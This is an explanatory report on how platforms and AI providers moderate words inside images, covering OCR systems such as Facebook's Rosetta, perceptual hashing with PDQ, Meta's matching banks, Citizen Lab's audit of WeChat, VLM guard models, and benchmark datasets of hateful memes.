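# What Social Media Moderation of Text in Images Shows About Safeguards for Multimodal AI

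## Why are words inside images hard to moderate?

Text-in-image content is any image that contains readable words, such as a meme, a screenshot or a captioned photograph. Social media companies must decide which of these images break their rules, which is part of content moderation. Companies that run multimodal AI models, which handle images as well as text, now have a similar job because their users send screenshots and photographed documents and ask the models to draw posters and signs.

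The definition is deliberately broad. The web standards body W3C uses a narrower term, "image of text", and its *Images of Text (No Exception)* excludes words in a picture that has other significant content. Using that definition for moderation would leave out most memes. *Rosetta* (2018), which describes Facebook's system for extracting text from pictures, includes photographs of street signs, storefronts and restaurant menus. Memes also vary in type. For *Memes in the Wild* (2021), Kirk, Jun and colleagues collected 2,840 memes from the image-sharing site Pinterest and sorted them with an image classifier. About 77% were traditional memes, 15% were only text, and 7% were screenshots.

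A typed comment reaches a platform as a string of character codes, which a text filter can check using a list of banned words or a trained model. An ordinary photo file stores the words in the picture as pixels that are darker or lighter than their neighbors, not as character codes. If someone posts a picture of a written insult and types nothing, the text filter has nothing to check.

This gap exists in current products. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that scores text and images for harm. It scores images for violence, self-harm and adult sexual content, but its guide marks the categories for hate, harassment and advice on illegal acts as "Text only". An image sent without text gets a score of 0 in those categories, even if it contains that kind of content.

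### Reading and judging

Moderating words inside images involves two tasks, and a system can do either one perfectly and still fail at the other. The first is reading, which means finding the words and turning them into text. The second is judging, which means working out what the words and the picture mean together and whether that meaning breaks a rule.

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a much-used test set of memes, gives the standard example of why judging a meme requires considering its words and picture together. The sentence "love the way you smell today" is a compliment on its own, and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but the sentence printed over the skunk is an insult. Printed over roses, it is a compliment again. If the skunk stays but the words change to "skunks have a very particular smell", the meme is just a remark about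 skunks.

The caption is easy to read, since it is six plain words. But a filter that scores only the words must give the sentence the same score over the skunk as over the roses, so it gets one of them wrong. A filter that scores only the picture must give the skunk the same score with either of its two captions, so it also gets one wrong.

A filter that scores the words and the picture separately and then adds the scores will still make mistakes. Kiela and colleagues give a second example of an insult, "look how many people love you" over a tumbleweed. Suppose the filter flags any total above a threshold, and correctly flags both this meme and the compliment about someone's smell over a skunk. If the pictures are swapped, the four scores stay the same, so the two new totals have the same sum as the old ones, and at least one of them must exceed the threshold. That flag would be a mistake,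 because the compliment about smell is merely odd over a tumbleweed, and "look how many people love you" over a skunk is more puzzling than mean. To classify all four memes correctly, a filter has to respond to the particular combination of words and picture.

Judging a meme takes a written policy and some knowledge of the world, as well as an understanding of the joke. The skunk meme is rude, but it is not hate speech under Kiela and colleagues' definition, because it does not attack anyone for a characteristic such as race, religion or disability. The same definition excludes attacks on terrorist groups.

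Judging a meme can also require reading the surrounding conversation. Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, gathered 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and Weibo, along with the posts that carried them. One of the memes looks normal by itself but becomes hateful, on grounds of health, when read with its post. Adding the post often failed to improve detection by the AI models they tested, and sometimes made it worse.

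Software also makes many mistakes when it reads the words in an image. Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, ran three widely used text-extraction tools on real memes about COVID-19 and politics. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually in the image. The best tool had a rate of 0.52 and the worst 0.81. Some of these errors may be trivial. In *MemeTrace* (2026), a system for tracing where memes come from, the extracted text often included watermarks, which add words without changing the message.

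The errors still affect how memes are classified. Breiteneder and colleagues tested an existing classifier that sorts memes into three levels of harm, replacing the correct captions with the best tool's output. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, fell from 0.52 to 0.41. A classifier they had designed to rely less on the words fell only from 0.54 to 0.50.

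Kirk and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when they changed only the source of the text in a set of Facebook's memes. A text-only classifier scored 0.41 with the correct captions and 0.32 with extracted ones, while three classifiers that also used the picture lost between 0.03 and 0.07. Facebook's test set supplies the correct text with every meme, so it tests only how well a system judges memes, not how well it extracts their text. Kirk and colleagues concluded that scores on it overstate how well a system would do in practice, which seems right for any system that has to extract the words itself.

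### The tools

Optical character recognition (OCR) software finds the words in an image and turns them into machine-readable text. A separate system has to judge the content. Facebook said it needed more than traditional OCR because traditional OCR recognizes characters but ignores the picture around them.

An image fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of data that software computes from an image. A company keeps the fingerprints of images it has already judged in a matching bank and compares new uploads against them. If an upload matches, the company applies its earlier verdict without reading the words in the image or judging it again. Ofcom, the UK regulator, stresses in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) that the kind of fingerprint used to find near-copies compares how similar two images are, not what they depict.

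Matching new images against known violations is difficult when the meaning depends on a few words. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example with three nearly identical images. The first is a misleading headline about public health, and the second is a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top. In the third, two small word changes have made the headline accurate. A loose match catches the screenshot but also removes the accurate headline, while a strict match misses the screenshot.

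A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as hateful and not hateful. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach explain in *Algorithmic content moderation* that classification, unlike matching, can deal with content that has no earlier version in a database. A classifier usually produces a score, and the company picks the score at which an item is flagged. What to do with a flagged item is a separate decision. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and another system determines whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer.

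A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text. It can read the words in an image and judge the content in one pass. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small VLM from NVIDIA that serves as a guard model, a separate model that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe under a written policy.

When a single model both reads and interprets the words in an image, a wrong verdict does not show which step failed. Some developers separate the two tasks partly for this reason. The detection system in *Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering* (2025) has its own OCR step, which its developers found easier to debug and still useful for stylized or distorted lettering that strong VLMs failed to read. Pan (2025), in *Read as You See*, separates the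 tasks further by turning the whole meme into a written description, which a text-only language model then judges. Microsoft sells a moderation service with optional OCR. When OCR is on, the service extracts up to 1,000 characters from the image and analyzes them together with the picture.

### Measuring a filter

Suppose a filter checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are harmful. These counts are invented:

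| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
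- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 80 of 278, or 29%.

Most of this filter's flags are mistakes, even though it wrongly flags only one harmless image in fifty, because harmless images are so much more common than harmful ones. If prevalence were 0.1%, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 4%.

Companies do not always use these words in the same way. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.10% to 0.11%, but this was a share of views, so a post that a million people see counts far more than one that ten people see. Meta's "enforcement precision" is further from the usual meaning. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If the invented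 filter deleted everything it flagged, the equivalent figure would be about 2%, although 71% of its deletions would be wrong.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when harm is rare. The filter in the table is 98% accurate, and a filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. Macro-F1 is one answer to this. For each class, researchers first compute F1 from precision (P) and recall (R):

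F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 is 0.42 for the harmful class, where precision is 0.29 and recall is 0.80, and 0.99 for the harmless class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.71, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The filter that never flags anything scores about 0.50. Macro-F1 still depends on prevalence, so the same filter in the table would score 0.89 on a test set where half the images are harmful.

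AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. Suppose two harmful images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless image, so AUROC is 83%. Kiela and colleagues recommend it as the main measure for their memes. It is useful for comparing classifiers, but it does not give the number of harmless posts a company would flag at the threshold it uses.

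### Where the checks sit

A social media platform can check an image before or after other users see it. After the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, people tried to upload copies of the attacker's video to Facebook about 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of these before they appeared, according to the company's figures in Gorwa and colleagues, and the rest went up. For ordinary posts, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company's software removes most violating posts automatically, often before anyone has seen them, and passes other suspect posts to review teams.

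With an AI model, the exchange is between one user and the provider's system, and there are two places to check it. An input filter checks what the user sends before the model answers. For example, Microsoft describes organizations that extract text from an image with OCR and moderate the text before passing the image to a model. An output filter checks what the model produces, such as a written answer about an image or a new image with words in it, before the user sees it.

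A provider can use both refusals and checks by a separate model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the safety document for an image generator, says the system first refuses requests that break the rules. A separate model then checks all the text and images going into the generator, and the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's service for developers can instead return moderation scores for the input and output, but the model generates its answer regardless, and the developer decides what to do with the scores. If the developer streams the answer to the user as the model writes it, the scores arrive only once the answer is complete.

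## How do platforms read text in images and recognise images they have seen before?

Large platforms both compare an image's fingerprint with a matching bank and read the words in the image. The comparison works only if someone has already judged a copy. Reading the words takes a lot of computing, much more than the comparison, but it works on images that nobody has seen before.

The 2018 account of Rosetta, the text-reading system for Facebook and Instagram, is old but unusually detailed. Facebook said then that Rosetta extracted text from more than a billion public images and video frames a day, in real time and on ordinary processors.

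### How Rosetta read an image

Rosetta first used a simple classifier to estimate the probability that an image contained any text, and only images above a threshold went on to the slower steps. If the classifier missed the text in an image, no later step would read it.

To find the words, Rosetta next resized the image so that its longer side measured 800 pixels and passed it to a detector based on Faster R-CNN, a neural network design for locating objects in pictures. The network turns the image into a grid of visual features, proposes rectangles that might contain an object, and scores each one. Rosetta's version classified each rectangle as text or not text and discarded any that largely overlapped a higher-scoring one. Words are wider than most of the objects Faster R-CNN was designed for, so the engineers had it try rectangles in seven shapes and five sizes at every position.

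Rosetta then cut out each word, scaled it to a height of 32 pixels without changing its proportions, and ran a separate network to recognize it. At each position from left to right, this network gave a probability for every character in its alphabet. The number of positions depends on the word's width, not its number of letters, so one letter can fill several positions. The alphabet therefore includes a blank. In an example from Facebook's research paper, the output for LEARNING is "L-EE-A-RR-N-I-NN-G", where the dashes are blanks. The software merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. It keeps a double letter, like the one in HELLO, only if the network puts a blank between the two letters.

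To train a network like this, engineers need a measure of how wrong its output is, called a loss. If the loss scored each position separately, people would have to mark where every letter begins and ends. Rosetta used a sequence loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which needs only the correct word. Call one choice of character or blank at every position a path. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its choices, and CTC adds up all the paths that collapse to the right word:

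P(word) = sum of P(path) over every path that collapses to the word

The loss is −log P(word), so it falls as the network puts more probability on those paths. Suppose there are two positions, the correct word is "A", and at each position the network gives A a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.3. Three paths collapse to "A": A twice, A then a blank, and a blank then A. P("A") is therefore 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72.

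Networks with this loss were hard to train, so the engineers had to start with very short words and gradually move to longer ones. The trained network could read words of any length, including words that were not in its training data. Another model, with a fixed number of character slots, could not read long web addresses. The engineers also considered having the network choose each word from a dictionary. This is more accurate when the vocabulary is fixed in advance, but dictionaries leave out web addresses, special symbols and much of the slang in memes.

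Rosetta stored the words and their positions in a database for other systems to use, but did not itself check whether content broke the rules. Those systems included photo search and hate speech classifiers, some of which analysed the words and the picture together.

### What the speed cost

Finding the words took more computing than any other step, so the engineers made most of their compromises in that step. They replaced the core of the detector with a lighter network that ran 4.57 times as fast as a standard one. They stored the detector's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, which lowered accuracy by about 0.2%. They also kept only 100 candidate rectangles per image instead of 1,000, which doubled the speed and lowered average accuracy slightly. Accuracy may have fallen more on long screenshots. If each rectangle yields at most one word, Rosetta could have read no more than 100 words of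 a 300-word post.

The 800-pixel limit was a similar trade-off. Facebook found that larger images improved detection slightly but took much longer to process. That improvement is also an average, and small text probably suffers more than it suggests, while a meme caption in large capitals would lose almost nothing. A phone screenshot 2,400 pixels tall shrinks to a third of its size, so letters 30 pixels high shrink to 10 before detection. If Rosetta cut its words from the shrunken image, as the order of the steps suggests, enlarging them to 32 pixels could not restore strokes that had already blurred together.

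Higher image resolution would not fix distorted text, and Facebook listed rotated, warped and obscured text among its remaining challenges. Its engineers were experimenting with tilted rectangles and with a step that would straighten words before reading them.

Facebook reported accuracy only relative to an undisclosed baseline, so outsiders cannot tell what share of words Rosetta misread. The tools that Breiteneder and colleagues tested did so badly on real memes that it would be unwise to assume the share was small.

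### Training data and languages

Training Rosetta required images in which the words were already marked. The public COCO-Text collection had more than 63,000 images, but too few had captions laid over a picture, as memes do. The engineers wrote software that added words to public Facebook photos without text, using many fonts, sizes and distortions. Some of the words imitated web addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. The software made about 400,000 training images.

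Facebook said it invested in synthetic images because labeling by hand takes longer as the number of languages grows, and because the look of text on its platforms changed quickly. It changed partly because people who put spam or other banned material into images kept adapting. Software can produce examples of a new style sooner than people can find and label them.

Training on synthetic images helped, but real images worked better. A detector trained only on real images from COCO-Text scored 40% higher than one trained only on synthetic images. The best detector scored 57% higher than the synthetic-only one. It was trained first on synthetic images, then on COCO-Text, and finally on a few thousand images that people had labeled for Facebook. In Arabic, starting with synthetic images improved recognition a lot when hand-labeled images were scarce, and less as their number grew. The software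 that generated the synthetic images skipped a step that fits words to the surfaces in a scene, because Facebook was mainly interested in meme-style captions. This made Rosetta less accurate on street signs and storefronts.

A single recognition model handled several scripts, including Arabic and Hindi. It read Arabic from left to right and then reversed the letters, which worked well. But Facebook warned that one model for many languages risked "being mediocre for each language". It also noted that most published research covered English or other languages in the Latin alphabet.

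### Exact and similar fingerprints

Matching is useful because people repost the same images so often. Facebook said in 2020 that each piece of misinformation its fact-checkers identified might have thousands or millions of copies.

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash such as MD5, which software computes from the bytes of a file. Identical files have identical hashes. If even one byte changes, the hash is completely different, so a copy saved in another format does not match, though it may look the same.

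Ofcom's overview deals with perceptual hashes, which software computes from the picture as it appears on screen. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the free release of PDQ, a perceptual hash that the company used. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) outlines how it works. PDQ averages the image down to a coarse version and measures how strongly each of 256 patterns of light and dark appears in it. It writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for the others. To compare two images, software counts how many of the 256 bits differ. PDQ's developers consider a difference of 30 bits or fewer a confident match.

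That threshold leaves a wide margin against accidental matches. Two unrelated images should differ in about half their bits, or 128. If the bits behaved like independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8, and a difference of 30 would be about 12 standard deviations below the average. In practice the bits are not quite independent, because pictures of the same kind often have similar layouts, but accidental matches should still be rare.

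Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. When they saved copies in another format, 99.96% still matched the originals. Most copies with a short word printed in one corner matched, but just over half of those with a large, opaque logo did not. PDQ did badly on cropped and rotated copies, as its documentation warns. It took roughly four times as long to compute as MD5, though both took less than a tenth of a second for most images.

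Adding small words to an image barely changes its coarse patterns of light and dark. This is useful to police, who want to find every copy of a known photograph even if someone has stamped text on it, but with memes it causes the problem in Meta's example of the corrected headline.

One remedy is to read the words as well. Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) describes SimSearchNet++, a neural network trained to recognize altered copies of images, including crops and screenshots. When the images contained text, the system used OCR to verify the match. Facebook did not report how many mistakes this prevented. *PIXELMOD* (Paudel, Ling and colleagues, 2024) also used OCR, together with perceptual hashes, to find misleading images on Twitter that might need a warning label. It did this better than existing methods of comparing images.

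### How a matching bank works

Meta calls its matching banks Media Matching Service banks. The most detailed description of them is in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation.

When human reviewers find an image that breaks the rules, they can nominate it for a bank. Software then turns the image into a hash and stores it in a bank for a particular policy or one section of a policy, such as a bank that covers only criminal organizations. Two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank that enforces the policy on dangerous organizations. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon Depicting ...*, some teams add images in response to an event, and others add them before a risky period such as an election.

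The system's response to a match depends on how Meta has set up the bank. It can delete the post, put a warning screen over the image, or give guidance to a human reviewer. Some banks contain images that Meta has judged harmless. A match with one of these images protects the post from deletion and saves reviewers from judging the image again.

Meta can set a bank to check images at upload, before anyone sees them, or to search posts that are already on the platform. Adding an image to a bank can therefore remove old posts, as happened with a cartoon about the Colombian police that a reviewer had banked by mistake. Because one wrong entry affects every copy, Meta monitors appeals and has automatic alerts for unusual numbers of them. Some teams also use what Meta calls an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a group of matching posts after a few successful appeals so that reviewers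 can look at the image again.

Companies also share fingerprints. *Meta Launches New Content Moderation Tool as It Takes Chair of Counter-Terrorism NGO* (Clegg, 2022) describes the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. The database stores hashes of terrorist images and videos, so members can look for copies without sharing the files themselves. Meta also released Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, free software that smaller companies can use to find and remove copies on their own platforms.

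### An outside audit of WeChat

Most public information about these systems comes from the companies that run them. WeChat, Tencent's Chinese messaging app, is an exception because outside researchers ran experiments to work out how its filters operated. Chinese law holds platforms responsible for what their users post. WeChat's filters mainly target political content, but they use the familiar components of OCR, similarity matching and exact matching.

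*(Can’t) Picture This* (2018), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, studies Moments, a feed that WeChat users share with their friends. The researchers posted images from a foreign account and checked 60 seconds later whether an account registered in mainland China could see them. WeChat gave no notice when it hid an image, and the user who posted it could still see it.

The researchers found that WeChat ran two separate checks on images. One used OCR to read the words in an image and compared them with a list of blocked keywords and keyword combinations. The other compared the picture with a blacklist of particular images. If an image failed either check, WeChat usually hid it within 5 to 30 seconds, so friends could see it briefly.

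WeChat did not seem to judge what an image depicted. Tencent advertised a classifier that recognized categories such as guns, knives and crowds, but when the researchers posted the company's own sample images for these categories, WeChat let all of them through. The OCR check relied on a keyword list, which cannot distinguish a banned slogan from a news report that quotes it. Facebook left that judgment to its classifiers. The researchers also got altered versions of blocked images past both of WeChat's checks while keeping them recognizable to people.

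In a live chat, a check that took 30 seconds would finish after the recipient had seen the image. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) explains how WeChat dealt with this. When a user sent an image, the server computed its MD5 hash and looked it up in an index of blocked files, which was quick. If the hash was in the index, WeChat blocked the image. If not, WeChat delivered the image immediately and queued it for slower OCR and similarity checks. If either check found a problem, WeChat added the hash to the index and blocked the file from then on. This kept the chat fast, but at least one person received each banned file before WeChat blocked it.

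To confirm that the index used MD5, the researchers exploited a known weakness in the algorithm to give a banned photograph and their own logo the same hash. After they sent the photograph, WeChat blocked the logo too.

WeChat kept separate indexes for group chats and one-to-one chats, and it was stricter where more people could see an image. Of 111 images that it blocked somewhere, it blocked 109 on Moments, 109 in group chats and only 36 in one-to-one chats. The researchers planted 198 test files in the indexes and retried each one after up to about a month, and WeChat still blocked 187. It also kept blocking some files after Tencent had apparently removed the image from its blacklist. Unlike Meta, WeChat had no index of harmless images that would let it skip the slow checks.

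The researchers could not tell how Tencent chose images for the blacklist. In many of the censored articles they examined, Tencent had blacklisted every picture, including ones that were not sensitive in themselves. They suspect that it took many of the blacklisted images from such articles. If so, its procedure was much looser than having two reviewers agree on each image.

Testing also changed what WeChat blocked. Sending a banned image for the first time added its hash to the index, so an image that got through one day could be blocked the next. In earlier work, Citizen Lab had found little blocking in chats on one day and much more on the following day, and had found that group chats blocked fewer images than Moments. The 2019 study attributes both results to the researchers' testing method. An auditor who tried each image only once would have badly underestimated how much WeChat blocked.

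### What newer models have replaced

Meta has said a good deal about using new AI models in place of human reviewers, but much less about whether those models replace older software such as Rosetta.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced in March that the company was testing more advanced systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online. The earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Meta said it would give a new system the main role only after it had consistently outperformed the existing ones in tests. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools used large language models and that Meta would rely less on outside contractors.

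heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarizes a later *Financial Times* report that language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to raise that to nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that in Meta's own tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. These figures compare the models with human reviewers, not with the older classifiers, and they do not separate text in images from other content. Meta's announcement in March mentioned neither OCR nor Rosetta.

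The companies' technical papers are clearer, and they show the new models working alongside the older methods. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system that Meta's AI researchers built to detect misleading advertisements. A VLM separately summarises the advertisement and the web page it links to. A text-only model compares the two summaries and judges them against the policy, much as Pan's text-only model judged written descriptions of memes. The data for each advertisement still includes text that OCR extracted from its images.

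In this design the judging model never sees the picture, so it misses anything the summary leaves out. To reduce this risk, the researchers reward the VLM during training when its summary leads the judging model to the right verdict. One benefit of the design is that a policy change requires retraining only the text model. The researchers trained one version of that model with invented summaries of misleading advertisements in place of real examples. Its F1 on misleading advertisements was within 0.2% of that of the version trained on all the data. This suggests that a platform could start enforcing a new rule before collecting examples of violations, although the researchers tested only one kind of violation.

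Cost is another reason to keep older methods. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that TikTok uses for videos, where running a VLM on every upload would be too expensive. A less expensive first stage compares each new video with a bank of high-risk examples and passes only those that resemble one to the VLM. This stage filtered out 97.5% of the traffic. Its matching is looser than PDQ's, because it looks for videos with similar content as well as copies. The system has no separate OCR step, and the VLM's training data included questions about words in pictures, so the VLM presumably reads any words on the screen itself.

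The complete system cost 1.5% as much as running the VLM on everything. In a live trial covering 12 kinds of violation, automatic actions rose by 41% and precision improved by 19%. The VLM had to be trained on moderation examples to be useful. Before that training, its best F1 was 0.31, below the 0.37 of a conventional classifier that used both images and text. Training raised the VLM's F1 to 0.61.

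Like Rosetta, TikTok's system uses a filter that needs little compute to select what a more compute-intensive model processes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this filter can miss violations. They also drew their test videos from those the filter had passed on, so an F1 of 0.61 does not account for any violations it discarded before they reached the VLM.

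## What do the meme datasets contain, and what do they test?

Most published figures for how well software judges memes come from a few datasets of images that people have labeled. A score depends on which memes the dataset's builders kept, who labeled them and what information the software received with each image. The most widely used dataset is Hateful Memes, which Facebook released in 2020 with a public competition.

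### How Facebook built Hateful Memes

Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Annotators from an outside company then removed memes that were not in English or that contained nudity, calls to violence or other seriously harmful material. Facebook also removed memes with slurs, because it considered slurs hateful regardless of the picture. About 46,000 memes remained.

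The creators of memes are usually unknown, so Facebook had no clear right to share the originals. It rebuilt them with pictures licensed from Getty Images, a stock photo agency. Annotators searched for a picture that would preserve each meme's meaning and dropped the meme if they found none. They used a purpose-built tool to lay the original words over the new picture. The tool recorded the words as text, so the dataset has an exact caption for every meme.

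A different group of annotators rated each rebuilt meme as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful or unclear. Kiela and colleagues report three ratings per meme in one place and five in another. The annotators had four hours of training in Facebook's definition of hate speech, followed by three trial runs with feedback. Experts settled strong disagreements, and Facebook discarded a meme if the experts disagreed too. The whole process took annotators an average of 27 minutes per meme in the final dataset.

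For each hateful meme, annotators then looked for the smallest change to the picture or the words that would make it harmless. The result is a benign confounder, like the compliment printed over roses in the skunk example. If replacing the picture and replacing the words each worked, neither part was hateful alone, and Kiela and colleagues call the original multimodal hate. If replacing one part could not make the meme harmless, the part that remained was probably hateful by itself. They call this unimodal hate, and the hateful part was nearly always the words.

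The finished dataset has 10,000 memes. Facebook set aside 1,000 of them as a test set with a fixed make-up:

- 40% multimodal hate
- 10% unimodal hate
- 20% benign confounders with a new picture
- 20% benign confounders with new words
- 10% harmless memes chosen at random

This make-up limits the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the picture or only the words. As with the skunk and the roses, a text-only classifier gives a hateful meme and its confounder with a new picture the same label, so it must get one of them wrong. If each of these 200 confounders has its own hateful partner in the test set, a text-only classifier can be right on at most 80% of the memes. The confounders with new words limit a picture-only classifier in the same way. A classifier therefore needs both picture and words to exceed 80% accuracy, but it might reach 70% with only one.

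Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, count 1,750 examples of unimodal hate in the training set and 1,300 of multimodal hate. Most of the hate in the training set can therefore be recognized from one part of the meme alone, usually the words, compared with only a fifth of the hate in the test set. The researchers' models did quite well on confounders with new words and badly on those with new pictures, as a model that relied mainly on the caption would.

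### The first results

These are the main scores that Kiela and colleagues reported on the test set in 2020. Later models do much better.

| | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only (the better of two models by AUROC) | 52.4% | 57.7% |
| Words only | 62.8% | 69.0% |
| Average of a picture score and a word score | 63.2% | 69.3% |
| Best combined model | 69.5% | 75.4% |
| Trained people | 84.7% | not measured |

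The best combined model scored only 6.4 points of AUROC higher than the text-only model. Guessing gives 50%, so the text-only model achieved three quarters of the best model's improvement over guessing, on a test that Facebook had designed to make text-only models fail. Averaging separate scores for the picture and the words added almost nothing, as expected if the hard memes depend on particular combinations of the two. The best model's accuracy of 69.5% is also below the 80% that words alone could reach in principle, so that score alone does not show that the model understood any combination.

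People who saw both the picture and the caption scored 84.7%, which is more than anyone could reliably get from the captions alone. The gain was small because the models of 2020 failed to use the information that the pictures add.

Some of the text-only model's success probably came from recognizing topics. In the development set, which researchers use to tune their models, 47% of the hateful memes attacked people for their race or ethnicity and 39% for their religion. A model can learn that captions about race or religion are more often hateful, but confounders make this less useful. For example, "dishwasher", used in the dataset as an insult to women, is one of the most common words in multimodal hate, but it is just as prominent in the confounders that keep a hateful meme's words but replace its image.

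The confounders did not remove every shortcut. According to Kirk and colleagues, the winner of Facebook's competition exploited a simple statistical bias from the way the company generated the dataset. Facebook decided the competition on a new test set of 2,000 memes. Lippe and colleagues found that it contained no unimodal hate, and that 674 of its memes were confounders that Facebook had chosen because an existing model got them wrong. Scores on this set are not comparable with those in the table.

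### What Hateful Memes leaves out

Because Hateful Memes supplies every caption as text, it tests judging and not reading.

Removing slurs also left out some of the most obvious cases a platform faces. Some slurs remained, and Facebook later classed 2% of the hateful memes in the development set as using one. Still, a good score is little evidence of whether a system would catch a slur in stylized lettering, which may be hard to read even though it is easy to judge.

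Hateful Memes also covers only one format, captioned pictures. It has no screenshots of conversations or blocks of text on a plain background. Kirk and colleagues took models trained on Hateful Memes and tested them on their Pinterest collection, which includes both. When they used extracted text for both collections, two of the three classifiers that combined picture and words scored 0.09 lower in F1 on the Pinterest memes than on Hateful Memes, and the third scored 0.02 higher. The Pinterest labels came from the search terms used to find each image, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

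Half of the test memes are hateful, a far higher share than in a real feed. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of hateful memes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, which would make it about as accurate as the best model of 2020. On the test set, 70% of its flags would be correct, but if only 0.1% of memes were hateful, about one flag in 430 would be correct. Test sets designed to be more realistic still contain a much larger share of hateful memes than that. *Feels Bad Man* (2022) describes a test set of memes from 4chan that deliberately includes more harmless memes than hateful ones, because most memes on social media are harmless, but 43% of the set is still hateful.

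### Other collections

Other researchers have collected memes that people actually posted, and many have used different labels. MAMI covers misogyny and comes from a competition that Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022) describe in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced HarMeme, which covers COVID-19. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) built *AHA-Memes* because most earlier work was in English and no Arabic dataset labeled types of hate in enough detail. M3, from Xing and colleagues, contains memes with their posts.

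| Dataset | Source | Main labels | Language | Memes | Labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | Rebuilt from public US groups | Hateful or not | English | 10,000 | 50% of test set, 36% of training set |
| MAMI | Twitter, Reddit and meme sites | Misogynous or not, and four types | English | 11,000 | 50% |
| HarMeme | Mainly Google Images, some Instagram | Very harmful, partially harmful or harmless, and the target | English | 3,544 | 35% |
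| AHA-Memes | Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X | Hateful or not, and type of attack | Arabic | 5,000 | 37% |
| M3 | 4chan, X and Weibo, with posts | Hateful or normal, and eight categories | Mostly English and Chinese | 2,455 | 54% |

The datasets use "hateful" and "harmful" to mean different things. HarMeme counts a meme as harmful if it could damage any person, organization or community, including their reputation. One example compares American news channels to China, implying that the channels censor the news. Pramanick and colleagues consider it harmful to the channels but neither hateful nor offensive. Under the definition in Hateful Memes, it would not count as hateful, because the channels are not a protected group. A classifier trained on one dataset could reproduce its labels perfectly and still do badly on the other.

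On HarMeme, calling every meme harmless gives an accuracy of 65%. The text-only model scored 70%, the best combined model 81% and people 91%. Combining picture and words therefore helped more than it had on Hateful Memes, but not all of the gain came from understanding the joke. The researchers used a tool that estimates which parts of an image influenced a decision, and found that Donald Trump's face was one of the influences when the best model called a harmless meme very harmful. Trump appeared in many of the dataset's memes, most of them labelled "very harmful", and HarMeme has no benign confounders to discourage this kind of shortcut. *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) later extended the dataset with memes about US politics, which might or might not weaken the association between Trump and that label.

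In MAMI, the same problem appears as false alarms. The best of 65 teams reached a macro-F1 of 0.83, but the median was 0.68. At least three quarters of the teams wrongly flagged each of 109 harmless test memes out of 500, while only 12 of the 500 misogynous ones were missed by that many teams. Among the 109, 38% contained words common in misogynous memes, such as "kitchen" or "dishwasher", and 31% showed close-ups of women. Some expressed feminist ideas, and a few quoted a sexist phrase and then reversed its meaning with another line or picture. A platform that used these classifiers to remove misogynous memes would also remove many replies to misogyny.

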